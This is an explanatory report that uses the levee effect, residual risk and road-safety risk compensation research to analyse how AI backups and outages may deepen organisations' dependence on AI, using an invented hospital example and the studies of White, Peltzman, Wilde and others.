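# The levee effect and risk compensation as a model for AI dependence

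## What levees, backups and dependence on AI have in common

Flood researchers have described the levee effect since the 1940s. A levee keeps out the small floods that come every few years, so people build on the land behind it and stop preparing for high water. The rare flood that gets through then does more damage than it would have done without the levee. Backups for AI systems may have a similar effect on the organisations that install them.

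Suppose a hospital rents an AI service to draft discharge letters and sort incoming referrals. The service goes down about once a month, and on those days the clerks who used to do this work do it again. The hospital then signs a contract with a second supplier, whose model takes over whenever the first one stops, so the clerks have to step in perhaps once a year. The hospital may then give the AI more to do, such as planning beds or coding bills, and may not train a successor when the clerk who knows how to sort referrals by hand retires.

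If the hospital hands over more work and keeps fewer people who can do it, it will have fewer bad days, but those that still come will be much worse. The geographer Gilbert White described this pattern for levees, and the economist Sam Peltzman and the psychologist Gerald Wilde later made related arguments about drivers and car safety. It is hard to discuss whether the pattern applies to AI without a few terms from disaster research, because the everyday word "risk" covers several quantities that can move in opposite directions.

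### Risk in a town by a river

A hazard is a damaging event, together with how often it occurs. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, part of a United Nations reference site, defines hazards to include human activities that may cause injury, damage or economic disruption, so AI outages count as well as floods.

Exposure is whatever is in a hazard's path. PreventionWeb's *Exposure* gives two examples from the Pacific in late 2013. Typhoon Lekima, with winds of about 240 kilometres an hour, had no impact on people or property. Typhoon Haiyan, a few weeks later, affected 11 million people and caused more than 6,000 casualties. Haiyan was also stronger, with winds of 315 kilometres an hour, so exposure was not the only difference between the storms, but wind speed alone does not explain why Haiyan affected so many people and Lekima affected none.

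Vulnerability is the share of the exposed value that the hazard destroys. A house on stilts and a house with its boiler in the basement may be equally exposed to the river, but the second will lose far more in a flood.

In *Expected Annual Loss*, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency multiplies exposure by the yearly frequency of the hazard and by the percentage of the exposed value that one such event destroys. The result is an average over many years, and the losses in most single years will be far from it.

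In an invented example, a town has 200 houses on its flood plain, each worth $250,000, so $50 million of property is exposed to flooding. An ordinary flood comes once every ten years on average and destroys a fifth of that value. A great flood comes once every hundred years on average and destroys half. Ordinary floods therefore cost the town an average of $50 million × 0.1 × 0.2 = $1 million a year, and great floods cost $50 million × 0.01 × 0.5 = $0.25 million, for a total of $1.25 million a year.

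The town builds a levee that stops every ordinary flood but not a great one. Its expected yearly loss drops to $0.25 million. This remaining loss is the residual risk, the risk that stays after a protection is in place. UNDRR, the UN's disaster office, adds in its definition in *Disaster risk* (2017) that because some risk remains, communities must keep up their capacity for emergency response and recovery, which in this town would include its boats.

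Over the next thirty years, the dry land behind the levee fills with houses. There are now 800, many with finished basements, and hardly anyone owns a sandbag, so a great flood would destroy 60% of the houses' value instead of 50%.

| | No levee | Levee, same town | Levee, larger town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | $50 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| Loss in an ordinary flood | $10 million | none | none |
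| Loss in a great flood | $25 million | $25 million | $120 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $1.25 million | $0.25 million | $1.2 million |
| Yearly loss per $100 of property | $2.50 | $0.50 | $0.60 |

The town's average yearly loss is about what it was before the levee. A great flood is now almost five times as destructive, which matters a great deal if the town could absorb a $25 million loss but would not survive a $120 million one. But the owner of any one house bears less than a quarter of the old risk per dollar (FEMA also publishes this figure, as a loss rate), and four times as many families live by the river, presumably because they like it there. People can therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the levee backfired. The same will happen with AI, so it helps to say each time which row is in dispute.

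### The same sum for a hospital

Delegation means handing a task or a decision to an AI system. Delegated work is the hospital's exposure: if the AI stops, this is what stops with it. Manual capacity is the share of the delegated work that people could still do at short notice without AI. Whatever they couldn't do is, roughly, the hospital's vulnerability. (UNDRR lists capacity as a separate factor beside vulnerability. Folding it in keeps the sum to three terms.) So:

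expected yearly loss = outage days per year × work delegated per day × (1 − manual capacity)

Suppose the hospital delegates 80 hours of clerical work a day to the AI, which is down twelve days a year, and the clerks could cover half of that work during an outage. The hospital loses 12 × 80 × 0.5 = 480 hours of work a year. If the second supplier cuts the downtime to one day, the loss falls to 40 hours.

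Losing skill would not be enough to cancel that gain. If the clerks lost all their skill, manual capacity would fall from a half to zero, vulnerability would double to its maximum of 100%, and the yearly loss would rise to 80 hours, still far below 480. To cancel the gain, the hospital would also have to delegate six times as much work as before. Delegation has no comparable limit, at least while there is more work to hand over, so it is the main quantity to check in any claim that a backup has made things worse on average. The worst day, however, becomes worse with any growth in delegation or any loss of manual capacity.

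The calculation leaves out how long an outage lasts. If discharge letters go out three hours late, it is a nuisance, but the clerks can catch up that afternoon. After three weeks without the service, the backlog is too large for that, and the clerks will no longer be able to keep up by working overtime as they did on the first day. Manual capacity therefore depends on the length of the outage, and an organisation that has only had short outages knows little about how it would cope with a long one.

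### AI fallbacks and human fallbacks

An AI fallback is a backup in which another AI system takes over when the first fails. Commonly, software sends each request to one company's model and, if it gets an error, to another company's. Users may never notice the switch. In a human fallback, the work passes to people or to a procedure that involves no AI. For example, hospital ward staff might fill in paper forms and make urgent referrals by phone.

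These two measures act on different terms of the formula. Automatic switching reduces the number of outage days at the hospital but leaves the clerks' abilities as they were, or lets them fade. The folder of forms raises manual capacity, provided that people have practised with it, and so reduces the harm from each outage without changing the number of outages.

Using a second AI service as a backup leaves a residual risk that it will fail at the same time as the first. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which are run by competing companies, all went down within about an hour and a half of one another. Outages are common, as Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) noted at the time, but all three at once is unusual. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI reported a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure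 problem, and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologised to unnamed "compute partners". Anthropic leases computing power from SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), though Anthropic had not said whether its trouble came from Memphis.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables a system and its backup together. Nobody had confirmed one in this case, but a hospital with Claude as its main service and Grok as its reserve would still have had trouble with both for well over two hours that morning. Cursor, a programming tool that draws on models from several suppliers, also went down, and the company blamed the problems at Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Some people on social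 media speculated that users who had lost those two services moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's account of a routing error doesn't support that, but the worry is reasonable, because if many organisations name the same reserve supplier, they will all switch to it at once.

The most common advice after such an event doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of backup. In ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told businesses to adopt multi-model strategies, fallback workflows and continuity plans. Using several models is an AI fallback, while a fallback workflow could be either kind. Listing the two kinds together makes sense for protection against next month's outage, but they could have quite different effects on what the hospital delegates over the next five years and on whom it trains.

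### What dependence consists of

In this report, an organisation is dependent on AI when it has delegated much of its work, has little manual capacity left, and would lose a lot by giving AI up. People often use the word for just one of these conditions, and its use in research also varies. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 descriptions of AI risks from 74 earlier frameworks. It has one category for over-reliance on AI, including emotional and material dependence, and another for the loss of human agency that may follow when people delegate key decisions. The two categories overlap, and neither measures how well anyone would cope without AI.

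Delegation, manual capacity and the cost of withdrawing tend to change together, but not always, and a backup may change one without affecting the others. In the first weeks after a handover, the AI does all of the work, but the clerks still remember how to do it. Manual capacity can also shrink without anyone forgetting anything, because it is measured as a share of the work. Clerks who could cover half of 80 hours a day can cover only a tenth of 400. Skill can also decline before any work is delegated. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the human ability to do it. A hospital that cancels its training for referral clerks a year before it buys the software has lowered its future manual capacity without delegating anything.

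The cost of withdrawing is the harm an organisation would suffer by giving up AI permanently, whereas manual capacity is its ability to work without AI for a short time. A hospital might manage by hand for a day but be unable to give up AI, because it has promised family doctors a reply within the hour and has closed the office where twenty clerks worked. Competition can make withdrawing harder. Kulveit and Douglas's group expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that let AI systems decide. A hospital can also have no manual capacity for a task that it could drop without harm, such as writing minutes of meetings that nobody attended in person and few people read.

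A second supplier makes the first easy to leave. The hospital can bargain over price, and it no longer has to fear that one company will go bankrupt or withdraw a model. It depends less on any single company, but giving up AI altogether would be as hard as before, and will become harder if the hospital delegates more because the service is more reliable.

Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual disempowerment" to mean the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. This can happen without a sudden failure, so a calculation of yearly losses from outages would not include it.

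### Three positions

People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about what will happen at the hospital. On one view, backups deepen dependence. The second supplier makes the AI reliable, so the hospital delegates more to it and the clerks lose the monthly practice that kept them competent. When both suppliers eventually fail together, nobody is prepared. This is the levee argument applied to AI, and supporting it requires evidence that the backup itself causes the change.

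A sceptic can reply that the comparison fails. The hospital may delegate more because AI is cheap, does the work well and keeps improving, and it might have delegated just as quickly with one supplier and a monthly outage. In that case the backup prevents some losses without causing any others. An AI service is also not much like a river, because engineers can repair it within hours, and users can move work to another system far more easily than they could move a house off a flood plain.

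The remaining position is that a backup's effect on dependence varies with the kind of backup. On this view, an AI fallback hides failures from the people who would have to cope with them, while a human fallback, if staff use it, keeps them in practice and shows them how much they have handed over. The second supplier would then increase the hospital's dependence, while practising with the paper forms would reduce it, so a hospital that paid for a second supplier might have even more reason to rehearse with the forms.

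## Why flood researchers hold that protection can raise losses

The levee argument usually starts with Gilbert White, who worked on water planning in Washington in the 1930s. In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), he argued that the country's flood losses were high because people had moved onto floodplains. In most river basins, the floods had hardly changed. "Floods are 'acts of God,' but flood losses are largely acts of man," he wrote. He estimated average annual property damage at more than $75 million, and probably more than $95 million.

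White blamed part of this movement on federal policy. In 1936 the government took responsibility for flood protection across the country, and it paid at least half the cost of the works. This made flood plains safer for the people already there, but it also encouraged newcomers to settle land that might otherwise have stayed empty. In his view, flood forecasts and disaster relief had a similar effect because they made living by a river less expensive. Congress asked for no limits on building in return. White concluded that individuals and local governments were becoming increasingly dependent on the federal government, and that the policy did not help them look for other ways to cope.

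He was much more careful about levees. He wrote that in towns they "apparently do not cause major changes in land use", and he thought they tended to discourage heavy building on the land left outside them. He saw one special disadvantage in levees, which was that a flood that overtops one causes the maximum loss, whereas a reservoir or a widened channel still prevents part of the damage when the water exceeds its capacity. His warning that protection might attract enough settlement to raise average losses was about reservoirs and channel improvements. He called the evidence for it meagre and said only that it seemed possible.

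Later readers have stated the claim more strongly than White did. Reuss (1993), in *Water Resources People and Issues*, credited White with demonstrating that flood works can increase damage when unsuspecting people develop the land behind them. White's dissertation contains the main parts of that argument, but he had not demonstrated it.

White returned to the question in the 1950s with better data, including aerial photographs and more precise counts of buildings. *Changes in urban occupance of flood plains in the United States* (White, 1958) presented the work of a group of six at the University of Chicago. According to a summary in the magazine Resources, the country had spent $4 billion on reducing flood danger in the 21 years since 1936, yet average yearly losses had kept rising, and the rise had not slowed much. Developers were building before work on an announced flood project had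 begun. The group described the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds the federal levees, as "one of the major real estate developers in the country", though against its inclinations.

These findings fit the idea that protection attracts building, but the United States also had more people and more wealth in 1957 than in 1936. Flood losses could have risen for that reason alone, without any levee effect, and they might have risen even faster without the $4 billion. To choose between this simpler explanation and the levee effect, we need to know why people build behind levees and what they would have done otherwise.

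### Why people move in and stop preparing

The best-known explanation is that levees give people a false sense of safety. People notice that the levee has kept out every flood so far and assume it always will. Engineers often design levees for the "hundred-year flood", the water level that the river has a 1% chance of reaching in any one year. Over a typical thirty-year mortgage, the chance of at least one such flood is about one in four.

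People can also move behind a levee because they correctly understand that the land is now safer. In the invented town from the previous section, the expected yearly loss per $100 of property fell from $2.50 to $0.60, even after the town had grown. A family that turned down a riverside house at the higher expected loss might sensibly accept it at the lower one.

White thought that some people had settled on flood plains because they did not know about the floods, but that many more had weighed the risk and wanted the flat ground, the good soil or the water. He quoted Arthur Wellington, a leading authority on where to lay railways, who advised builders to accept flood damage at a few points every eight to fifteen years if the valley gave them easy gradients. Owners of summer cottages near Washington and Los Angeles also accepted the risk, because their cottages were cheap and stood empty part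 of the year.

A warning about residual risk may correct a false sense of safety, but it will not necessarily change the mind of someone who has already accounted for that risk. Nor would it necessarily sway the managers of the hospital with two AI suppliers, if they delegated more because they had correctly judged that outages would be rare. A decision that is sound for the person who makes it can also cause losses for others. White noted that the railway builders had counted their own savings but not the losses of the towns that followed the railways into the valleys.

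Levees can also make people less aware of flood risk. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, cite a survey of 400 people in flood-prone areas in which 90% named earlier floods as the main reason they were aware of the risk and only 5% mentioned official information. Awareness is high just after a flood and then fades quickly. Without a levee, a small flood every few years would renew it. A levee stops those small floods, so residents may go for decades without a reminder, and newcomers may never have had one.

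Preparation can lapse for the same reason. White described a steel plant near Wheeling, on the Ohio River, whose managers had mapped the height of every division of the works above low water. When a flood was coming, the staff hoisted the machinery, carried out the office records and set up pumps for the clean-up, all in a planned order. Officials estimated that this had more than halved the plant's losses in a large flood. White thought emergency measures could cut average losses by at least 15% in most urban areas, and by as much as 50% in good conditions. A levee was planned for the plant. Once it was built, the managers would have had less reason to keep the maps up to date and the staff in practice, though they would still have needed both in a flood that overtopped it.

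White also described two shopkeepers in an Ohio River town who received the same flood forecast in 1936. One spent $200 moving his whole stock to higher ground. The other relied on the forecast height and piled his goods just above five feet. The water rose several feet higher, and he lost $3,000 worth of goods. As White pointed out, people who act on a forecast that is too low can lose more than they would have with no forecast.

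Insurance can lapse without anyone becoming careless. In the United States, owners with federally backed mortgages must insure against floods if their homes lie in a mapped flood zone. Once the authorities accredit a levee, that requirement ends for the homes behind it. Longenecker (2019), in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, found that levees left residents more vulnerable in this way. A flood destroys the same share of a house's value whether or not the house is insured, so vulnerability as defined earlier stays the same, but uninsured owners may be unable to rebuild.

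Developers can profit from building behind a levee even if they judge the risk perfectly, because a company that sells a house in the year it finishes the work does not bear the loss when the levee fails twenty years later. White reported that in the 1940s speculators had already bought large parts of the Yazoo backwater area in Mississippi, hoping to sell when protection made settlement possible. The developers his group observed in the 1950s also acted before the engineers did.

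### A simulated town

Di Baldassarre and colleagues combined several of these causes in a mathematical model of a town on a river. They wanted to see whether a few simple rules about floods, money and memory could produce the pattern that flood researchers describe.

The model tracks the town's size G, the distance D from its centre to the river, the height H of its levee and its awareness of floods M. Size is an area in square metres, which also stands for population and wealth. Awareness starts at zero and rises with each flood. When the river is high, the model works out the share F of the town that the water destroys. With the constants that the researchers chose, the rule is:

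F = 1 − exp[−(W + 0.5H) / (0.01D)] if W + 0.5H is greater than H, and otherwise F = 0

W is how many metres the river would rise above its banks without a levee. The levee adds a further 0.5H to the water's height because it stops the river from spreading over its flood plain. The condition at the end is whether the water tops the levee. If it does, the damage is greater when the water is higher and when the town is closer to the river.

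Suppose a river rises 5 metres above its banks and the town lies 2,000 metres away with no levee. The flood destroys 22% of the town. Now suppose the town has built an 8-metre levee and its centre has moved to 1,000 metres from the river. The levee raises the water level in a flood by 4 metres, so it keeps out only floods that would otherwise have risen less than 4 metres. The 5-metre flood now reaches 9 metres, tops the levee and destroys 59% of the town. The move alone would have raised the damage to 39%, and the levee alone to 36%.

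Some evidence from real rivers supports the claim that levees raise flood levels, a harm that does not depend on how people behave behind them. Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite an analysis of 203 river gauges in Illinois and Iowa which found that levees had raised high water considerably. White had reported a similar effect in the Illinois and Yazoo valleys, where neighbouring districts built competing levees and pushed flood crests several feet above the height they had planned for.

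The other rules govern what happens between floods and what each flood changes:

| | Between floods, per year | When a flood gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Size G | dG/dt = 0.02 × (1 − D/5000) × G | Falls by the damage and by the cost of any work on the levee |
| Distance D | dD/dt = (M − D/12000) × 10000/√G | No sudden change |
| Levee height H | dH/dt = −0.003 × H | Rises by 1.1 times the height by which the water topped it, if the town chooses to build |
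| Awareness M | dM/dt = −0.05 × M | Rises by F, or by half of F if the town raises the levee |

Under the first rule, a town would grow faster near the river, by 2% a year right beside it and not at all 5,000 metres away. After a flood, the town raises its levee only if the damage was greater than the cost of the work and the town can still afford it.

After a bad flood, awareness (M) is high and pushes the town's centre away from the river, but M halves in about fourteen years, and the town then drifts back. A town with a hundred times the area drifts at a tenth of the speed, because resettling many people is harder than resettling a few. The last entry in the table represents the false sense of safety, since people who see a higher levee built feel only half of the shock.

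The researchers used the model to simulate 2,000 years in an imaginary village called WetTown, which began as one hectare of buildings 2,000 metres from the river. They compared cheap, moderately priced and very expensive levees. In the first set of runs, levees decayed by about half in 200 years.

When levees were very expensive, WetTown never became rich enough to build one. Every high water flooded the town, but the damage was moderate and it kept growing. After about a thousand years it was too large to move easily and stayed at a steady distance from the river. When levees were cheap, the town built one straight after the first flood. It then escaped small floods but suffered rare, catastrophic ones. It moved back and forth between the river and safer ground, and grew less than in the other two scenarios. When levees were moderately priced, the town developed exactly as it did with very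 expensive ones until about year 700, when it could afford its first levee. Its centre then moved closer to the river, and some floods no longer reached it, but others became worse.

In a second set of runs, with better-built levees that lost only about 5% of their height in 200 years, the town with cheap levees grew the most. Very few floods got in, but those that did were more destructive than before because awareness had fallen very low and the town stood close to the water. So whether cheap levees left WetTown richer or poorer in the long run depended on how well they lasted. Both sets showed the change from frequent small floods to rare disasters.

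The researchers built the simulation on the assumption that people feel safer than they should, so it cannot show whether they do. They found that this assumption can produce the levee pattern when combined with fading memory, the appeal of being near the river and the extra height of the water. They call the model an "educated hypothesis" about how such places work in general and advise against using it to predict what will happen in a particular town.

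They also describe a similar real case, the town of Occhiobello on the Po in northern Italy. People there raised the levee repeatedly from the late nineteenth century, and the population grew along with it. Growth paused during the Second World War. In 1951 the levee failed, and the flood reduced the population much more sharply than the war had. The authorities then built higher levees, and growth resumed. One town's history is not enough to separate the levee's effect from other causes, but the sequence is what we would expect from the model.

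### When the government cannot refuse

WetTown pays for its own levees. On many American rivers, the federal government pays much of the cost, which gives people another reason to move to a flood plain. They may expect the government to build or strengthen a levee once enough people live there.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used flood protection as an example in a 1977 paper about why governments may do better to bind themselves to rules. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) opens by quoting the passage. Suppose it would be best for society if nobody built on a certain flood plain, but if houses did stand there, it would be best to protect them. The government announces that it will not build a levee. If people believed the announcement, they would stay away, and no levee would be necessary.

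People have no reason to believe a government that says it won't build a levee to protect new houses on a flood plain. They can see that once the houses are up, a government that wants the best outcome will change its mind. So they build, and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds the levee. Nobody has misjudged the river, and the government has chosen sensibly at each step, yet society would have been better off without the houses and the levee. Kydland and Prescott's remedy is a law against building on the flood plain, so that the government never has to choose whether to protect houses there.

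In this account, the houses come before the levee, which also matters for interpreting the evidence. When many houses stand behind a levee, the levee may have attracted them, or people may have built it to protect houses that were already there.

Ouazad and Kahn estimated how much the lack of commitment might matter. In their model of a city, households choose where to live, developers decide whether to build, and a government chooses which neighbourhoods to protect in each decade. They compared a government that commits to a whole plan at the start with one that decides afresh every decade. The government that can commit builds a levee system and then lets it gradually decay, because promising upkeep would bring more people on to the flood plain. The government that cannot commit builds a much larger system, and the inflow of people is three to four times as large.

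Both governments in this comparison build levees, so the figure measures the effect of a government being unable to commit, not the effect of having a levee. The figure comes from a simulation, although Ouazad and Kahn estimated household behaviour from census records for 1940 to 2010. The simulated households correctly anticipate what the government will do and how the city will change, so neither a false sense of safety nor fading memory contributes to the large inflow.

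In another simulation, Ouazad and Kahn gave some neighbourhoods a levee that worked for a single period and then disappeared. People kept moving there long afterwards, and the effects lasted for more than five decades, because moving is costly, houses last a long time, and people in the model like to live where others already live. The levee made the city's residents better off at first but worse off later, as the protection wore away and the settlement stayed. Ouazad and Kahn call this a spatial form of the Peltzman effect, after the economist's argument about drivers and safer cars.

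### What happened behind real levees

In the 1940s White knew of no well-defined attempt to measure how much protection had changed land use. Counting houses before and after a levee is built has a serious weakness, because many towns were growing anyway. If developers start work as soon as a project is announced, as they did in the 1950s, a count that begins when the levee is finished will also miss some of the growth it caused. Researchers therefore need to compare the land behind a levee with a place that shows what would have happened without it.

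Ouazad and Kahn compared neighbourhoods just inside and just outside the areas protected under the Flood Control Act of 1936 and later acts, and followed the gap between them over several decades. This is better than comparing leveed areas with the rest of the country, because the neighbourhoods that later received levees started with cheaper houses, fewer people per square mile and a larger share of minority residents. After 1936, house prices inside the boundary rose relative to those outside, and the share of Black residents fell.

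The result for population density is less clear. Ouazad and Kahn report that density rose or fell depending on the exact form of the statistical model, although later in the paper they summarise the effect as a significant increase. Their theory suggests why the direction might vary. Where there is no room for new houses, a levee raises the price of existing ones and changes who lives in them but does not add people. Where building is easy, the city may spread out and become less dense. Property in the river's path can rise in value in both cases, so density is an imperfect measure of exposure.

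Longenecker used tax records from American cities with levees to compare the value of homes behind levees with that of homes outside both the levees and the flood plain, before and after construction. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes growth that both groups shared. He found that levees were associated with a rise in the value of residential buildings at risk of flooding. But he studied only eight cities, and the method works only if home values in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the levee. That is hard to know when engineers choose where to build levees partly by where they expect a town to grow.

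A national comparison by Ding and colleagues (2023) found that urban growth on leveed flood plains in the United States was up by 62%, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. If the counties are a fair guide to what would have happened without the levees, a levee effect might explain the remaining 33 percentage points, just over half of the increase. The effect has weakened since the late 1970s and then reversed, possibly because of stricter rules on building in flood plains.

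Fusinato and colleagues (2026) reviewed 56 studies of the levee effect. They classified 39 (69.6%) as finding the effect and three (5.4%) as finding it absent or mitigated. However, their tally weights weak and strong studies equally, and researchers may be more likely to study levees in places where something has already gone wrong.

More importantly, 24 of the studies in the review (42.9%) measured only exposure. They could show that more people or buildings stood behind the levee, but not that losses had risen. Even if all 24 found the effect, at least 15 other studies also found it without relying on exposure alone.

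Growth alone does not prove that risk has gone up, because the levee has also made floods rarer. In the invented town, the levee cut the expected yearly loss to a fifth, $0.25 million, so the damage in a great flood would have to become five times as large before the average returned to its old level. If the property behind the levee grew by 62%, the figure from Ding and colleagues, and nothing else changed, the expected loss would be about $0.4 million a year, a third of what it was before the levee. The loss in a great flood, however, would rise from $25 million to about $40 million. A study that finds such growth is therefore good evidence that the worst flood will do more damage, but it does not yet show that floods will cost more on average than before the levee.

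The levee's effect on the country's flood losses also depends on where the newcomers would have lived otherwise. The town gained 600 houses, worth $150 million, after it built the levee. If those families came from high ground, they added about $0.9 million a year to the country's expected flood losses. If they came from an unprotected flood plain with the same river risks the town had before the levee, their expected loss fell from $3.75 million a year to $0.9 million. A researcher who counted only the houses behind the levee would record the same growth in both cases.

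## How far people offset safety measures

The offset is the share of a protection's expected benefit that people cancel by changing their behaviour. Many flood researchers have counted the houses behind levees without measuring the losses. Road safety researchers can get closer to measuring the offset because they can count deaths.

The expected benefit is what engineers predict if everyone carries on as before. Science Serving Society, a traffic safety website, gives the example of a redesigned guard rail that should cut deaths among drivers who hit it by 10%. If deaths in fact fall by only 6%, the offset is 40%, because drivers have cancelled four of the ten percentage points. The size of the offset separates three claims that people often run together:

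| Deaths after a measure that should cut them by 10% | Offset | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fall by 10% | 0% | People behave as before |
| Fall by 6% | 40% | Risk compensation: people take back some of the safety |
| Stay the same | 100% | Risk homeostasis: people return to a fixed level of risk |
| Rise by 2% | 120% | The measure backfires |

Evidence that people drive a little faster in a safer car supports risk compensation, but it does not show that they end up as unsafe as before, let alone that the car should not have been made safer. Risk homeostasis also conflicts with backfiring, because people who always return to the same level of risk cannot stay above it for long.

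### Peltzman and the price of fast driving

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of whether these rules had saved lives.

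*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) sets out Peltzman's reasoning. Driving faster or less carefully saves time and may be fun, but it raises the chance of death. Peltzman treated that extra chance as the price of what he called driving intensity. A seat belt lowers the price, and people usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Drivers who gain some safety may therefore give up part of it to arrive earlier. They are then better off by their own standards, and probably still safer than without the belt. The argument gives a reason to expect some offset but does not establish how much.

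A seat belt does not protect a pedestrian whom the driver hits. Suppose 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 pedestrians and cyclists die on a country's roads each year, and new rules cut a car occupant's chance of dying in a crash by a fifth. If everyone drives as before, the rules save 7,000 lives. For total deaths to stay at 40,000, all types of crashes would have to become 21% more common. Deaths among car occupants would then fall slightly, to about 33,900, while deaths among pedestrians and cyclists would rise to about 6,100. The effect of more careless driving should therefore be clearest in deaths outside the car, and many later researchers have looked for it there.

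Peltzman used American accident data from 1947 to 1972 to study changes over time and differences between places. To predict the death rate without the rules, he estimated equations that linked road deaths to economic and other conditions. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he put forward "most confidently", which was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". He also found that some of the burden of accidents had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and that accidents with property damage had increased.

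This claim was that the offset was about 100%, not that total deaths rose. In a longer work from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) described the evidence more mildly, as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

The weak point in Peltzman's study was his prediction of how many deaths would have occurred without the rules. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations for changes over time and concluded that they were too unstable to use for predictions. It also objected that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors, and that his comparison across places disagreed with his comparison over time. His conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual accidents. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer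 data. He found that the rules had reduced deaths substantially, with little or no sign of an offset.

*Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) avoided much of the problem by comparing vehicles instead of years. Robertson used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, and allowed for each vehicle's type and age. Cars that met the federal standards had far fewer occupant deaths per mile. They were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's reasoning implies they should have been in more. Robertson estimated that the standards prevented about 37,000 deaths over the four years. That estimate is less certain than it looks because people who drive regulated cars may differ from people who drive older ones, but it is far above zero.

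### Wilde's thermostat

Peltzman left the size of the offset open, but the psychologist Gerald Wilde argued in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982) that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on how much risk its members are willing to accept. He called this the target level of risk.

In Wilde's theory, drivers keep comparing the risk they feel with the risk they accept, which is their target. They speed up when the road feels safer than their target and slow down when it feels more dangerous. Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* compares the target to a thermostat setting. If you insulate a house but leave the thermostat at 20 degrees, the boiler runs less and the rooms stay at 20 degrees. The choices of all drivers together produce the accident rate, which affects how dangerous the road feels, but only after a delay. A safety measure can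 save lives during that delay, but once people notice that the road is safer, the accident rate should return to its earlier level.

Engineers therefore cannot make a lasting difference unless people come to want less risk. Vrolix explains that Wilde proposed four ways to change how much risk people want: rewarding safe behaviour, rewarding drivers who have not crashed, punishing unsafe behaviour and punishing drivers who have crashed.

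Wilde's best-known evidence came from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, and accident rates returned to their earlier level within about a year. Drivers were evidently careful while the change felt dangerous, which shows that people respond to danger they can feel. But driving on the right is not inherently safer than driving on the left, so almost any theory would predict a return to the old accident rate once Swedes got used to it. Testing homeostasis requires a change that makes driving permanently safer.

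Critics say the theory is hard to refute even with such a change, because Wilde did not explain how people set their target or how a researcher could measure it. If deaths fall and stay low, a defender can say that the target has dropped. Hoyes noted in *Risk homeostasis theory* that studies of accidents before and after a change can show what happened to losses, but not whether people had a target or whether anything changed it.

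A defender can also look for the missing risk outside driving. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes people who cut down on some unhealthy habits to make room for others they prefer, so that their overall death rate from lifestyle stays about the same. By that logic, a driver might offset the safety of a better car by smoking more or climbing ladders, which would not appear in counts of traffic deaths.

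The theory's one fairly firm prediction is that the benefit of a protective device should fade as people get used to it. Wilde claimed that road safety research had validated his theory, but O'Neill and Williams flatly rejected the claim in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*. Laws requiring seat belt use allow a better test than Sweden did, because a belt protects its wearer as well in the tenth year as in the first.

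### Seat-belt laws

New York passed the first American seat-belt law in December 1984, and by the end of 1997 every state except New Hampshire had followed. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav used the laws' different dates to separate the effect of belts from other changes on the roads.

Earlier researchers had reached conflicting conclusions. Some found that belt laws reduced deaths in cars, some found more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, and McCarthy, in 1999, found more fatal accidents overall. Garbacz saw little sign of an offset in 1985 but reported in the 1990s that greater belt use was associated with more deaths. Cohen and Einav found the same pattern when they simply compared states. Their explanation was that people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if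 belts save lives.

Comparing each state with itself over time reversed the result, and more belt use went with fewer deaths in cars. But a state might still promote belts because its deaths were rising. The estimated benefit nearly doubled when the analysis was then limited to changes in belt use produced by belt laws, which lawmakers had timed largely for political reasons.

If wearing a seat belt made people drive less carefully, deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should have risen with belt use. Cohen and Einav found no statistically significant change in those deaths. They calculated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 the government had predicted.

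Belts can save fewer lives than engineers predict even if nobody drives differently, so that gap, somewhere between 46% and 73%, may not all be an offset. Cohen and Einav point out that cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law and may have fewer crashes in which a belt could save them. Deaths outside cars also did not clearly rise, which is evidence against careless driving as the main cause. However, only about 5,000 people outside cars died each year, compared with 35,000 inside them, so a small increase would be hard to detect.

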